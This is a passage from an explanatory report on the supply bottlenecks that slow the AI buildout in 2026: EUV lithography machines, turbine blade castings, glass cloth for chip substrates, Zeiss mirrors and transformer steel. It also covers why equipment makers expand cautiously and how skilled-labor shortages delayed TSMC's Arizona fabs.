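| 2027 | 85 | 170 | Planned |
| 2028 | 110 | 220 | Under study |

Three months later, ASML said that its planned capacity for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Some were already eager to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

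The shortage developed quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, ASML took €5.4 billion of orders, including €3.6 billion for EUV machines, and said only that sales in 2026 would not fall below those of 2025 (ASML, 2025). By July 2026 it expected sales of €43–45 billion for the year, about a third more than in 2025.

ASML reported an order book of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025 and has since stopped publishing quarterly orders. Servicing and upgrades bring in about €10.5 billion a year, which leaves roughly €33.5 billion of annual sales for machines. At that rate, ASML would need about 14 months to fill the orders it had. That understates the wait for a new buyer in late 2026, because orders have been very strong since the end of 2025 and customers also share plans with ASML before they order. If existing customers already want more than ASML can make through 2028, a new buyer should expect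 to wait until 2029, or a little over two years, unless ASML gives it priority.

Suppose an EUV machine exposes 100 wafers an hour around the clock and each wafer needs 20 passes. The machine can then support 3,600 finished wafers a month, so a fab that makes 100,000 a month needs 28 machines, a third of the EUV machines ASML plans to build in 2027. If the fab gets only 14, it can make only 50,000 wafers a month, no matter how many etching and cleaning machines it has.

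By the end of March 2026, TSMC needed 1.5 times as much equipment as it had projected late in 2025, and by July it needed 1.9 times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. These figures cover every kind of tool, so the increase for EUV alone could be larger or smaller.

If TSMC had planned on 30 EUV machines for 2027 and now wanted 57, ASML's 85 machines would leave 28 for everyone else. If Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron wanted 50 between them, the industry would be short 22 machines, which could process about 80,000 wafers a month. Paying more would only change which companies got the machines.

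TSMC's spending has risen much less than its tool needs. The midpoint of its 2026 budget rose by only about 15% between January and July. This may be partly because a company can order a machine in one year and pay for most of it in the next. Tom's Hardware points out that more tools need not cost proportionally more. But supply also seems to be a constraint. In July the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion. In October he acknowledged that tools were in tight supply, though he said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance.

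Chipmakers can get some extra output without new machines. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers. The conversion leaves less capacity for customers who need 5 nm chips. TSMC's 3 nm revenue grew by more than a quarter between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its 5 nm revenue stayed about flat despite the boom.

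## Which suppliers further upstream limit output?

A shortage at any level of the supply chain can hold back the finished product. In late 2026, the parts in shortest supply were probably cast turbine blades and a special glass cloth used inside chip packages. Electrical steel for transformers limited output less, at least for buyers who could import it.

### The scarcest part sets the pace

If every machine needs a fixed number of each part, and no part can replace another, then

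output = the smallest of (supply of each part ÷ number needed per machine)

Economists call this production in fixed proportions. The invented maker from the earlier example finishes 20 turbines a year, and each turbine needs 400 blades and 10 rotor discs. A customer pays to double the assembly line, but the foundry that casts the blades can raise its output by only 20%, from 8,000 to 9,600 a year.

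| Part | Yearly supply | Needed per turbine | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places on the assembly line | 40 | 1 | 40 turbines |
| Blades | 9,600 | 400 | 24 turbines |
| Rotor discs | 300 | 10 | 30 turbines |

The maker finishes 24 turbines a year, 20% more than before, and 16 places on the new line are empty. With 100 turbines on order, the wait falls from five years to a little over four, rather than to the two and a half the customer had paid for. If the foundry later doubles its output too, the maker's output rises further, but a shortage of discs then limits it to 30 turbines a year.

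The same rule applies inside the foundry, which needs furnaces, metal and ceramic cores. If the core maker can raise output by only 10%, the supply of blades can also grow by only 10%, and the turbine maker finishes 22 turbines. The core maker is three tiers back from the customer. The customer's money reaches it only if the turbine maker and the foundry both place larger orders.

Real factories have some slack. A foundry that cuts its scrap rate from 30% of castings to 20% ships 14% more blades from the same furnaces. A turbine maker can also run down its stocks, or build new machines with blades it had set aside for repairs, though it will need those blades later.

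GE Vernova's plans closely resemble the invented case. It plans to go from 20 to 24 GW a year, also a 20% increase, and Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* reports that castings and forgings arriving in 2027 will support this. The company expected to have almost 400 new production machines in its factories by the end of 2026, but machines alone would not have got it to 24 GW.

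### Blades and forgings

Metal normally solidifies as many small crystals, and a hot, spinning blade slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. The most heavily stressed blades are therefore single crystals. To make one, a foundry forms a wax model of the blade around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels, coats the model in more ceramic and melts the wax out. Workers pour in a nickel alloy under vacuum and draw the mold slowly out of the furnace, so the metal freezes from one end. A narrow spiral passage at that end lets only one crystal through, and it grows to fill the whole blade. If the core shifts by a fraction of a millimeter, the blade wall comes out too thin and the casting is scrap.

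Much of this skill lies in a particular foundry's settings and habits, which a newcomer can't learn from a drawing. According to Penn State, only a limited number of foundries can produce single-crystal blades, superalloys and coatings. Howmet and PCC are the best-known independent suppliers. The supply of large rotor forgings is similarly limited, because few companies own both a press big enough to shape them and the furnaces to heat-treat them.

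A turbine maker also has to approve each new source of blades. It cuts up trial castings, checks their crystal structure, and runs finished blades in a test engine or a working plant, because a hidden flaw may take thousands of hours to show. A reasonable guess is that approval takes two or three years for a new foundry, and less for an approved one that adds a furnace.

Jet engines need the same kind of casting. Consolidated Precision Products (CPP), a large American castings maker, gets about 70% of its revenue from aircraft engines and most of the rest from missiles and power equipment, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace to spend nearly $12 billion*. Jet engine parts are scarce too, and Aviation Week's *HPT Blade Supply Crunch Slows CFM56 Overhauls* reports that a lack of turbine blades is lengthening repairs to the CFM56, a common airliner engine.

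The smaller customer in this competition can face a large shortage even when the total shortage is small. Suppose a foundry sells 85% of its output to engine makers and 15% to turbine makers. By 2030 the engine makers want 30% more and the turbine makers 50% more, roughly in line with GE Aerospace's forecast for cast blades and vanes and GE Vernova's plans for turbines. If the foundry grows by 30%, its output falls only about 2% short of total demand. But if it serves the engine makers in full, the turbine makers bear the whole shortage and get 30% more blades instead of 50%.

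In September 2026 GE Aerospace, which has been separate from GE Vernova since General Electric broke up, agreed to buy CPP for $11.75 billion. That is 26 times what it expects CPP to earn in 2027 before interest, taxes and depreciation. Chief executive Larry Culp said the deal was about more than a near-term bottleneck (Ostrower and Johnsson, 2026, *Larry Culp explains what’s behind GE's mega acquisition*). GE Aerospace expects to expand CPP's capacity, but the purchase itself only transfers existing foundries to a jet engine maker, and turbine makers have some reason to worry that the new owner's orders will come before theirs.

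Turbines already in service need blades too. GE Vernova had 130 of its largest model, the HA, running in mid-2026 and 195 more under contract. Each gets a major overhaul about every four years, so overhauls will rise from around 33 a year to around 81 once all 325 are running. Siemens Energy is building up its own casting in Tampa, Florida, and its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the vast majority of the parts cast there would go to existing turbines.

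Bruch also gave the best evidence that this bottleneck is loosening. He said in August that castings and forgings had been a major concern six to nine months earlier and that the company had since made substantial progress, though he expected several more quarters of "teething pains". Howmet's revenue from gas turbine parts rose 45% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Howmet Posts 45% Gas Turbine Revenue Growth and Claims Market Share Gains* (2026), and Howmet's customers wanted still more parts. The world's supply of blades grew by less than 45%, because Howmet also took business from competitors and probably raised its prices.

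So castings no longer seem to keep the big turbine makers below their announced plans, but they probably limit how far anyone could exceed those plans. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants turbines for its data centers, calls blade and vane casting the limiting factor, and SpaceX is hiring for its own foundry in Texas. Musk expects the foundry to bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner, but Manufacturing Today's *Why SpaceX is moving into gas turbine manufacturing* describes this as unproven. A turbine maker would still have to accept the foundry's blades.

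### Glass cloth and film in chip packages

An AI accelerator's processor and memory sit on a substrate, a small board with many layers of wiring that connects them to the main circuit board. Ordinary board material expands more than silicon when it gets hot, so a large package made with it would warp until its connections broke. Substrate makers prevent this by building the substrate around a core that contains T-glass, a cloth of glass fibers that barely expands.

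The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of the world's T-glass. It melts the glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spins it into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies are trying to make a comparable material, but too little of their output is usable to matter much yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

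TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) forecast no new capacity from Nittobo before the middle of 2027. The company plans to triple its T-glass output between the financial years ending in March 2026 and March 2029. In August its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that even this would not be enough (TrendForce, *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*). One reason is that packages keep getting bigger. If each accelerator needed twice as much cloth by 2029, three times the cloth would be enough for only 1.5 times as many accelerators.

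The market for the cloth is small given how important it is. Nittobo expects its whole electronic materials business to bring in ¥77.8 billion this financial year, or about $500 million, which is roughly what TSMC takes in every day. A glassmaker entering the market would face years of failed melts for a share of that. Nittobo could surely charge far more, since the cloth is a trivial part of an accelerator's cost, but after increases of 20 to 30% it plans no more. Like TSMC, it is forgoing profits that would have been the strongest incentive for new competitors to enter.

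Testing slows entrants down further. A laminate maker must first test the new cloth, then a substrate maker tests the laminate, a packaging company tests the substrate, and finally the chip designer tests the complete package for warping and cracks. If each test takes four months, approval takes 16 months, and a failure at the last step can send everyone back to the first.

The substrate's outer layers depend on an even more dominant supplier, Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that makes nearly all the insulating film between the layers of wiring. It developed the film from its work on amino acids. Ajinomoto plans to increase its capacity by about 50% by 2030. In 2026, there are far fewer signs of a shortage of film than of cloth.

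Buyers often find out about suppliers like these only when something runs short. A chip designer's three substrate makers may all use cloth from the same company, so having three of them doesn't protect the designer if that company can't deliver. The substrate makers have little reason to disclose this, because a customer who knows their sources could bypass them. The early signs are also easy to misread. Lead times for the copper-clad laminates that contain the cloth rose from 8–10 weeks to more than 20, which can look like a problem at the laminate makers rather than a shortage of cloth.

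Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware that he had never seen an end customer directly approach a supplier in that part of the supply chain until Nvidia went to Nittobo. Others soon did the same. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have booked most of Nittobo's best cloth for 2026, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate. Hachemi thinks copper foil, solder mask or the laminates themselves could run short next.

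It is unclear whether the cloth shortage reduces the number of accelerators. Counterpoint Research expected substrate supply to fall about 20% short, with no newly built plants before 2027. But TSMC's wafers and packaging are short too, and each accelerator needs all three in fixed proportions, so only the scarcest limits the total. We can't tell which one that is from complaints about all three, and it may differ between buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company has secured all its components, so wafers are more likely to be its limit, while a smaller designer might have its wafers but be unable to get substrates.

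### Transformer steel and EUV mirrors

The core of a transformer is made of grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat the steel in a careful sequence to align its crystals, which reduces the energy lost as the magnetic field reverses. *Transformer troubles*, by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske, reports that the United States has one producer, AK Steel, and that prices have reached record highs. Many American transformer makers buy the steel, or partly finished cores, abroad.

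This steel is a weaker choke point than blades or glass cloth. More than a dozen mills elsewhere make it, including several in China, Japan and South Korea, and in 2025 JFE of Japan and JSW of India announced a large expansion of their joint production in India. Imports also make up about 80% of the American supply of power transformers, so a shortage of American steel directly affects only the remaining 20%. Tariffs could make the steel matter more by cutting off those imports. Thomas and colleagues name skilled labor and copper windings as further constraints.

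The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of optics for ASML's EUV machines. The machines focus EUV light with mirrors because glass absorbs it. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and its shape must be accurate to less than the width of an atom. Zeiss polishes, measures and corrects each mirror, then measures it again, using instruments it had to develop for the purpose.

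A standard EUV machine uses six of these mirrors to project the pattern, so ASML's plan to go from 65 machines in 2026 to 85 in 2027 raises the number of good mirrors it needs from 390 to 510. Zeiss also makes the lenses for ASML's immersion machines, and ASML wants to increase output of those at the same rate. ASML owns almost a quarter of Zeiss's chip-equipment arm and has helped pay for its growth, so the two can plan together, and an unexpected shortage is less likely than with glass cloth. It is unclear whether mirrors or something else limited ASML to 65 machines in 2026, but making 200 EUV machines in 2028 would first require Zeiss to expand mirror production.

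Companies rarely publish how long they take to approve a supplier, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Part | Makers | Time to qualify a new one | Latest expansion | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-crystal blades | A handful | 2–3 years | More castings for GE Vernova in 2027 | Tight, easing |
| Large rotor forgings | A handful | 1–3 years | More forgings for GE Vernova in 2027 | Tight, easing |
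| Electrical steel | One in the US, over a dozen elsewhere | About a year | India, later this decade | Costly, rarely the limit |
| T-glass cloth | Nittobo, about 90% | 1–2 years | Triple by March 2029 | Very tight |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto, nearly all | 1–2 years | About 50% more by 2030 | Little sign of shortage |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss only | No alternative in sight | Has to keep pace with ASML | Unclear |

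### A choke point that gave way

Neon prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but no major chipmaker reported having to halt production for lack of neon. The supply risk looked as serious then as the risk from glass cloth does now. The lasers in ASML's older machines use a gas mixture that is mostly neon, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half of the world's supply for chipmaking until the invasion stopped their work.

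Neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Chipmakers responded over the following years by building up stocks, while laser makers redesigned their equipment to use less gas and recycle more of it. New producers then filled much of the gap. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from within South Korea.

Neon was an easier case, though, because it is in the air everywhere, steelworks that already separate oxygen from air can collect it, and a laboratory can check its purity quickly. There is no similarly quick check for a turbine blade. Glass cloth is somewhere in between. A redesign might eventually help, as some chip companies are developing substrates with a solid glass core instead of the cloth. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, still calls this a potential next-generation technology, and the new substrates would have to pass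 the same chain of tests.

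## Why do equipment makers expand slowly when their order books are full?

Equipment makers expand slowly mainly because a new factory can outlast the boom that justified it. Twice in the past 25 years, turbine makers have had far more capacity than they could use, and both times they cut jobs. Scarcity is also profitable for the few companies that sell these machines, which gives them less reason to expand quickly. Turbine makers became more willing to expand in 2026, though they still preferred to add equipment to existing factories rather than build new ones.

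### Two busts in gas turbines

In the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas plants. Yearly gas turbine sales, which had peaked at 9 to 10 GW in the mid-1980s, passed 60 GW in the boom that began in 1997–98, according to an account from the trade magazine Gas Turbine World reprinted on RICHES's archive page *Footnote to History*.

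At the height of the boom, these companies planned to add 380 GW to an American total of 750 GW. The industry was growing by 2 to 3% a year, so it would have needed 14 to 21 years to absorb that much. In October 2001 regulators announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron. Within six months, developers had dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity, according to Sansom and Schaal, in *Why it happened?*

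General Electric, the largest manufacturer, underestimated how far turbine orders would fall. In December 2001 its chief executive, Jeff Immelt, said orders might fall a "little" the next year (Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001)). The company's factory in Greenville, South Carolina, shipped 69 heavy-duty turbines in the first quarter of 2002 and 33 in the same quarter of 2003, GE (2003) reported. By then the head of its power business, John Rice, expected new orders in 2003 and 2004 to be at most half the 2002 level, according to Modern Power Systems' *GE shows the H turbine to the world*.

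American gas turbine orders averaged less than 10 GW a year over the past two decades, then jumped to 51 GW in 2025, according to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026). Sales elsewhere kept factories going for some years, but in the 2010s world demand for the largest turbines fell too. In November 2017 Siemens expected demand to settle at around 110 large turbines a year, when the world's factories could make about 400. The company planned to cut about 6,900 jobs. A month later GE (2017) announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business.

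In October 2018 General Electric wrote off $22 billion of goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. GE (2018) told analysts that most of the charge related to its 2015 purchase of Alstom's power business. The charge used no cash and is evidence more of an overpriced acquisition than of idle factories, but managers who lived through it have good reason to distrust forecasts of rising demand. The industry also lost experienced staff in the lean years, which Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) lists among the obstacles to adding capacity now.

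Memory chips go through the same cycle faster. Memory makers expanded during the pandemic, when people bought more computers and phones. Demand dropped in 2022 while new output was still arriving. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, and Samsung's chip division lost about $11 billion in 2023. Micron and SK Hynix cut their investment sharply. A memory factory takes two years or more to build, so some of the projects they put off would have been producing chips by 2026, when AI companies were short of memory chips.

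### The value of waiting

A maker that fears another bust may pass up an expansion even when it expects the expansion to be profitable on average. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains why. A company can rarely recover the cost of a specialized factory, but it can often wait and learn more about demand before deciding. If it builds now, it gives up that chance, so the expected profit has to be large enough to make up for the loss.

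Suppose a plant costs 100 and takes two years to build. It earns 20 a year during a boom and 2 a year afterwards. The boom is equally likely to last ten years or end after year four, and the maker will know which after one year. The table shows undiscounted profit over the ten years.

| Choice | Boom lasts | Boom ends after year four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 8 × 20 − 100 = 60 | 2 × 20 + 6 × 2 − 100 = −48 | 6 |
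| Wait a year, build only if the boom lasts | 7 × 20 − 100 = 40 | 0 | 20 |

Building now makes money on average, but waiting is worth over three times as much. By waiting, the maker gives up one year of boom earnings but avoids a loss of 48 if the boom doesn't last. It should build immediately only if it thinks the boom has at least a 71% chance of lasting. If the chance is between 44% and 71%, the maker should still wait, even though the plant would be profitable on average.

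If expansion is cheaper, starting now can be better than waiting. If new machines in an existing hall gave the same extra output for 40 instead of 100, starting now would be worth 66 on average and waiting only 50. This fits how GE Vernova has expanded. *Siemens, GE Vernova Increase U.S. Investment to Meet Gas Turbine, Power Demand* (Levin, 2026) reports that almost half of the company's $600 million American investment program will help it deliver up to 80 heavy-duty turbines a year. That share is under $300 million, very little for a company with a backlog of $197 billion.

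The example makes waiting look better than it often is. A real maker won't know after one year how long the boom will last, and a competitor may take its customers while it waits. The risk of losing customers is smaller when competitors' order books are also full, as they are now.

Turbine executives gave similar reasons in March 2025. Tim Holt of Siemens Energy said the industry had been through at least two recent booms and busts. He said he felt turbine demand would keep growing if AI worked as well as people predicted, but that this feeling was a weak basis for spending hundreds of millions of dollars (McDonnell (2025), in *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren’t ready to bet on the AI boom*). Siemens Energy was also still recovering from expensive breakdowns in its wind turbines, which Holt blamed on expanding production too quickly.

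### Orders that buyers don't need

A full order book is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because shortages encourage customers to order more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) shows how this happens when a seller rations output according to order size.

Suppose five customers need 20 turbines each, and the maker has 50 to divide in proportion to their orders. If each customer orders 20, each gets 10. If one orders 40 instead, it gets about 17 and the other four get about eight each. They soon learn to order 40 as well, which brings everyone back to 10. The maker now has orders for 200 turbines from customers who need 100. If it expands enough to fill them all, the customers will cancel half their orders and half of the factory will be idle, even though nobody's needs have changed.

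Turbine makers sell dated slots instead of filling the same share of each buyer's order, so duplicate orders take other forms. A developer might reserve turbines from two makers for one plant, or reserve them for three sites and expect to build on one. McDonnell reported that Bill Newsom, who runs Mitsubishi's power business in the Americas, said in 2025 that technology companies were ordering turbines he expected they would never need.

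A non-refundable deposit discourages such orders. Let d be the deposit, which counts toward the price if the buyer takes the turbine. Let v be what the buyer gains by having the slot if it does need the turbine, and q the chance that it will. Reserving pays only if

q > d ÷ (v + d)

If there is no deposit, a customer gains by reserving a turbine even when it is very unlikely to need one. Suppose the turbine costs 100 and the deposit is 20, roughly the share that GE Vernova's customers have often put down. A utility that would gain 30 from using the slot reserves it only if it is at least 40% likely to need the turbine. An AI company racing its rivals might gain 180, so it would reserve even if the likelihood were only 10%. Deposits are therefore least effective at discouraging speculative orders from AI companies, whose forecasts turbine makers trust least.

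Deposits also don't protect a maker when its customers order in good faith but overestimate demand. In the boom around 2000, manufacturers rationed factory space and demanded reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits, according to RICHES, and a bust still followed. The deposits made cancelling expensive, but they couldn't bring in new orders once the country had too many power plants.

A large enough deposit can still change the decision about whether to build now. In the factory example, suppose customers will pay deposits only if the maker starts now, and the maker keeps 28 if the boom ends. Its loss in a bust then falls from 48 to 20, which makes building now worth as much as waiting.

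### How the expansion plans compare with demand

Power Magazine sets out the plans of the three big turbine makers, which are much larger than they were in early 2025.

| Maker | Starting point | Plan | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW a year, late 2026 | 30 GW in 2030 | 50% |
| Siemens Energy, large turbines | About 35 a year, 2026 | Over 50 in 2028 | Over 40% |
| Siemens Energy, mid-sized turbines | About 50 a year, 2025 | About 100 in 2028 | 100% |
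| Mitsubishi, gas plant equipment | 2024 shipments | At least 30% more by 2028, perhaps double later | 30–100% |

Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi count in financial years. Mitsubishi hopes to get its first 30% largely from existing factories, for example by building five to ten turbines of the same model in a row instead of switching between models.

Luckow estimates that the industry as a whole plans to increase capacity by roughly 30% by 2030. Wood Mackenzie puts current capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, so the increase would bring it to 78 to 91 GW. Forecasts differ on whether that is enough. Siemens Energy expects a market of 110 to 120 GW a year, which would leave the industry 19 to 42 GW short. Mitsubishi expects orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years, which would leave some of the new capacity idle. The two forecasts may not count exactly the same turbines, but the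 gap between them is too large for that to be the full explanation.

S&P Global's outlook weakens the case for building a new turbine factory. It projects that new gas plants will peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at around 60 GW a year. A factory opening in 2030 would start production just before the decline, when roughly a quarter to a third of the turbine-making capacity already planned would stand idle.

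Transformer makers have steadier demand because utilities have to replace old units and extend their grids whatever happens to AI. In *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* (2024), Schwartz found that manufacturers had become confident enough to invest in new capacity. Schwartz still expected shortages to take three to five years to ease, and the market to take longer to return to normal.

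TSMC spent about $41 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2025, and the midpoint of its 2026 budget range is around 50% higher. Its sales have grown almost as fast. The 2026 budget is about 35% of expected revenue, compared with just over half in 2021. TSMC may not be able to invest that large a share now, because chipmaking machines are scarce. But its chief executive, C.C. Wei, also said in January 2026 that he was nervous about the scale of the investment and that careless spending would be a disaster for the company.

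### Do the makers profit from scarcity?

A less sympathetic explanation is that when a market has only a few sellers, they earn more if supply is short, even without colluding. Suppose a maker sells 20 GW a year at a profit of 30 per gigawatt, or 600 in total. If it adds 5 GW and its profit per gigawatt falls to 26, it earns 650. The expansion adds only 50 a year because it also lowers the price of the original 20 GW. A newcomer selling the same 5 GW would earn 130. If the new capacity costs 100 a year, the newcomer would build it and the established maker would not.

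Margins offer some support for this. In the third quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's power business had earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization equal to 21.4% of revenue, up eight percentage points from a year earlier (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). The margin will probably keep rising, because the company won't start delivering most of its higher-priced orders from 2024 and 2025 until 2027 or later. General Electric's power division did even better in the last boom. In 2002, it made an operating profit of $6.3 billion on sales of almost $23 billion, a margin of about 27%.

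Schwartz found that margins on American power transformers had quadrupled since 2020, to about 20% of the unit cost, while prices had risen by 70 to 75%. On those figures, extra profit accounts for roughly 35 to 40% of the price increase. Transformer prices stayed high even after steel and copper prices steadied.

The makers have money to invest. GE Vernova (2026) returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of the year, and in October it doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion in additional buybacks in November, Windkraft-Journal reported. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that the company put "value over volume" and saw no reason to change its capacity plan, apart from perhaps making one or two more turbines through better productivity.

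Any sudden shortage would be expected to produce high margins, even one that the makers were trying hard to end. Buybacks aren't conclusive either, since shortages of skilled workers and castings may limit an expansion long before a shortage of cash does. The best evidence that caution matters more is that GE Vernova raised its target from 24 to 30 GW once customers paid in advance. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said customer down payments were funding the expansion. If the company had mainly wanted scarcity, it could have taken the deposits and kept the old target.

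Profit from scarcity probably explains part of why the makers don't expand further. A new factory might lower their own prices, so they would need to be very confident to build one, and they have little to fear from most newcomers, which lack a record of reliable machines. A rich buyer can overcome a maker's caution by taking on the risk of a bust, but if the maker also wants to protect its prices, the buyer has to compensate it for the profit it would lose on sales to everyone else.

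### What would make caution right again

Turbine makers were more willing to expand in 2026 partly because of down payments, but also because of who their customers were and how much they expected to earn from servicing. Most of GE Vernova's customers are utilities and other power producers, who would still need turbines if AI companies cut their spending. Siemens Energy expects about €400 million of service revenue over the lifetime of each gigawatt of equipment in its backlog, so a turbine sold at the end of a boom would keep bringing in revenue for years.

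In November, Siemens Energy's executives said that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). If it does, a factory started now and finished at the end of 2028 would have seven years of high demand, close to the eight in the example where the boom lasts. But the executives were forecasting demand for their own product, as Immelt was in 2001.

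The boom could still end early. Luckow points to the much higher cost of new gas plants and to growing local and state resistance to data centers. More efficient chips or other sources of power could also reduce the number of turbines that AI companies need, as Newsom expected in 2025.

If GE Vernova's customers dropped a quarter of their orders and reservations, as American developers did with their planned plants in 2001–02, the 122 GW the company had under contract at the end of September would fall to about 92 GW. At its planned output, that would keep its existing factories busy until mid-2030 instead of mid-2031. The cancellations would barely affect those factories for several years, but a new factory that opened in 2030 would have almost no backlog to work on.

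## How much time do skilled labor, permits and local opposition add?

A site can open late even if every machine arrives on time. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, a shortage of skilled workers probably adds months rather than years. Permits often take one to two years, but much of that can pass while the buyer waits for equipment. New power plants take about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to selling electricity. Local opposition is the hardest to predict, because it can cause no delay or end a project.

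### Electricians, pipefitters and linemen

A typical data center employs about 1,600 to 1,700 people during construction, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Crews at the largest campuses peak at 4,000 to 5,000, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Chip factories need more. TSMC had 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers in Arizona in November 2026 (Cirrone, 2026, in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*).

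Electricians do much of the work of building a data center, because the building mostly serves to deliver power to computers. Pipefitters install the cooling, and in a chip fab they also install the pipes for gases and chemicals. Linemen build the power lines outside the site. American apprenticeships usually last four or five years for electricians and pipefitters and three to four for linemen.

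Estimates of the shortage are rough. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimated that the construction industry would need 349,000 extra workers in 2026. That figure covers all American construction, as Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) points out, though articles about data centers often cite it. The consultancy PwC estimates in *The real risk to the AI economy* that the projects companies have announced but not yet built amount to almost a decade of work for the current workforce. Developers will drop many of those projects, so this doesn't mean a ten-year wait.

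Pay is better evidence, and it suggests a moderate shortage. The accounting firm KPMG found that pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians rose by nearly 7% a year from early 2024 to early 2026 in the dozen states where developers are building the most data centers. Pay across the whole American economy rose by about 4% a year over the same period (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). By comparison, GE Vernova's turbine prices rose by almost 50% in a single year.

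Some sites pay premiums well above the average. Electricians in Abilene, Texas, were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much, according to a CNBC report that Voltgrid News cites. Some skilled workers earn more than $200,000 a year including signing bonuses. Developers also pay for travel, meals and housing to bring in crews from other parts of the country.

Developers can easily afford to pay workers more. Accenture (2026) estimates that a year's delay at a 100-megawatt data center defers more than $1 billion of revenue for an AI company. Paying 1,650 workers an extra $100,000 each for a year would cost $165 million, or about two months of that revenue. Because revenue isn't profit, the extra pay would have to save more than two months to pay for itself, but it would still be a small price for opening half a year sooner.

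### Higher pay moves workers before it trains them

Suppose a region has 10,000 electricians. Each year 400 retire and 500 apprentices qualify. A new data center needs 2,000 electricians and hires them within weeks by offering double the usual wage, leaving 8,000 for every other site in the region.

Contractors respond by taking on 1,000 apprentices a year instead of 500. For the first five years this doesn't change how many qualify, and the region's workforce grows to only 10,500. After that it grows by 600 a year, so the region has its 2,000 additional electricians after about seven and a half years, long after the data center opens.

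Real regions have more slack in their labor supply. Electricians travel and come out of retirement, and apprentices do useful work long before they qualify. Crews can work 60 hours a week instead of 40, although tired people make more mistakes. Developers can also have factories assemble and wire whole electrical rooms, which reduces the work on site. As a result, a shortage of workers tends to slow a rich developer's project rather than stop it.

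American job figures show some of this movement between sites. In the year to November 2026, housebuilding contractors lost 27,800 jobs, while those building data centers, factories and offices added 80,600, Osmonbekov reports. Even if everyone who left housebuilding had moved to these sites, they would have filled only about a third of the new jobs. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, also doubts that data centers alone explain the slump in housebuilding and mainly blames high mortgage rates and house prices.

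### TSMC's Arizona fabs

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021. It expected to miss its target dates despite having money, government support and more experience building such factories than anyone else.

| Fab | Production date planned in December 2022 | Revised forecast | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 4 nm | 2024 | 2025 | End of 2024 |
| Second, 3 nm | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 |

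According to KTAR, a Phoenix radio station, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July 2023 that a lack of skilled workers was behind the first fab's expected delay from the original dates in TSMC (2022), and that the company was sending technicians from Taiwan to train local staff. About 12,000 people were working on the site each day, according to Gordon (2023), but TSMC was short of people who knew how to install the equipment in an advanced fab. Construction Dive (2023), in a story it later updated, reported that Liu blamed the second fab's delay on the labor shortage and difficulties with government funding.

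Arizona's construction unions rejected this explanation. Their leader, Aaron Butler, said local workers had been building fabs for Intel for 40 years, that the unions had supplied all the labor TSMC asked for, and that the company wanted an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers (Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*). Both sides had an interest in the dispute, but TSMC brought half of its construction workers from Texas and paid to move and house them, according to The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). This suggests that Phoenix did not have enough suitable workers.

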